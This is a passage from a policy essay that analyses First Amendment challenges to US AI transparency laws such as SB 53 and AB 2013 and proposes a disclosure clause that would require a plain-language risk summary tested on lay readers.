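The third objection is legal and applies only in the United States. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies say things as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, name SB 53 and RAISE among the laws that could face such a challenge. What matters most is which test a court applies:

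- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when the state dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state's interest must be substantial, and the law must advance it directly without going further than necessary.
- The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). It covers required statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most disclosure laws survive it.

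Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The advertisement did not mention that they might still owe court costs, which many people would not know are different from fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs. The ruling is a strong precedent for states that want to require disclosures for the sake of public understanding, because this disclosure was meant to stop laypeople from misunderstanding a true statement. But the disclosure concerned a plain fact about the lawyer's own terms, and judges disagree about how far the ruling applies beyond misleading advertisements.

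*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows the limit of this leniency. California had required social media companies to report how they moderated content, using categories the state had chosen. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, thought a state might require a company to disclose its existing policies, but that this law went further by making companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", such as hate speech and misinformation. The court therefore treated the reports as noncommercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

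A law can also lose the lenient test when scientists disagree about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that courts have struck down warnings that acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate might cause cancer, because scientists disputed the risk. A city's notice about cell phone radiation survived. So in court, the objection that the science of AI risk is unsettled becomes an argument that the required statement is "controversial".

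In the first AI case, which is still open, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the training-data law. A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law in March 2026. He thought it probably regulates commercial speech, because the disclosures help people compare the models on the market. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the case was far removed from misleading advertising, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. California told the appeals court in July that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the state, filed a brief supporting California. xAI presented its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court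 had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

A climate ruling from the same court may matter more for catastrophic risk. On 9 November 2026, a divided panel ruled on two California disclosure laws. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, which it regarded as facts about the business. But it held that the second law, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk, is probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that this law made companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The panel saw these predictions and judgments as subjective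 opinions on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and further review is likely.

Nobody can be sure how this would apply to AI, but statements about AI can be divided in the same way. "Volunteers who used the model scored 42, and the others scored 30" resembles an emissions figure, while "The risk of a catastrophe is low" resembles a climate risk assessment. Most people want to know the second, but a court is also most likely to treat it as an opinion the state may not compel.

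SB 53 is in a stronger legal position than the climate risk law because it requires developers to summarize assessments they have already made under frameworks they wrote themselves. However, California defends AB 2013 by arguing that it helps consumers choose between products, and that argument is weaker for catastrophic risk because choosing another product protects nobody. Courts are more likely to treat a required disclosure as commercial speech if it informs people as customers than if it informs them as voters. Legislators who wanted public understanding for democratic reasons might therefore have had a legal motive to say less about it, although nothing in the history of SB 53 shows that they thought this way.

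The First Amendment also allows a state office to publish its own estimate of how likely a disaster is. In the climate case, the panel would not let California make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, and it mentioned state estimates of those emissions as a less burdensome alternative.

### A clause that would require understanding

Unlike the pension and securities rules, European medicines law requires a company to show that readers understand its text, however long the sentences are. Before selling a medicine in the EU, the company must consult patients about the leaflet in the box, usually by having people read it and answer questions. Under the European Commission's guideline, 90% of them should be able to find a piece of information, and 90% of those should understand it, which comes to 81%, or about 16 people out of 20.

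A clause for SB 53 could combine that test with the separate lay summary from the clinical trials regulation:

> A large frontier developer shall publish with each transparency report a separate summary, of no more than 800 words, that adults without training in artificial intelligence can understand. For each catastrophic risk it has assessed, the developer shall state what it tested, what it found, who outside the company checked the work, what the test could not show, and what it has done in response. It shall also give any estimate it has made of how likely the harm is, or state that it has made none. Before publishing the summary, the developer shall have at least 100 such adults, of varied education, read it and answer questions that the Department of Technology has written. The developer shall publish the questions and the share of correct answers. Omitting a detail that appears in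 the transparency report does not make the summary misleading unless the detail would change a reasonable reader's view of the risk.

The summary of the invented weapons test with sixty volunteers might include this passage of about 70 words, assuming the company ran the test without outside help: "We asked 60 people with some biology training to plan how to make a biological weapon. Those who used our model scored 42 out of 100, and those who worked without it scored 30. They had two hours, so the test does not show what a group could do in two months. Nobody outside the company checked the results. We have not estimated how likely an attack is."

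A developer can comply with the clause while the science is unsettled. It must report the limits of its test but may say that it has no estimate, so it is under no pressure to invent a percentage. The weakness is that a company could avoid an embarrassing estimate by never making one, though readers would see that it hadn't and could ask why a competitor had.

The reader test should catch many misleading summaries, provided that the state writes good questions. If a developer wrote only that its model "does not reach our high-risk threshold", the department could ask, "Could this test have missed a dangerous model?" Readers who had concluded that the model was safe would answer wrongly, which would lower the published score. The test can't catch a false statement that everyone understands, as in the CIGNA case, but SB 53 already bans those. The last sentence of the clause protects companies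 that leave out minor details, so they should be less tempted to write defensively. Lawyers would argue about what a reasonable reader would think.

*Free speech.* Every sentence of the sample summary states a fact about the company's own work. This follows Sokhansanj and Arnold, who recommend asking for facts rather than judgments, tying them to the product, and not making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The sentence about estimates is the riskiest, because an estimate is a prediction even when the company made it voluntarily. A legislature should state that the rest of the clause survives if a court strikes that sentence out. California's climate case shows why, because a lower court must now decide whether the lawful emissions duties can stand without the unlawful one. An opponent could also object to the department's questions if they implied that AI is dangerous,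 so the department should ask only about what the summary says.

*Poor compliance.* The mutual fund study suggests that companies with bad news would write the least readable summaries. A published score would at least make that visible and give the attorney general evidence to take to court. The clause sets no pass mark, because a company could raise its score by leaving out whatever readers found difficult. With 100 readers and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is precise enough to identify a very bad summary but not to rank two decent ones. Testing 100 people is cheap for a large developer.

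The clause does least to answer the objection that nobody will read the summary. The reader test would show that 100 people understood it when asked to read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect very few others to open it, and they would probably be right. But a reporter on deadline could quote an 800-word summary without putting it into plain language first, and a legislator could read it on the way to a hearing.
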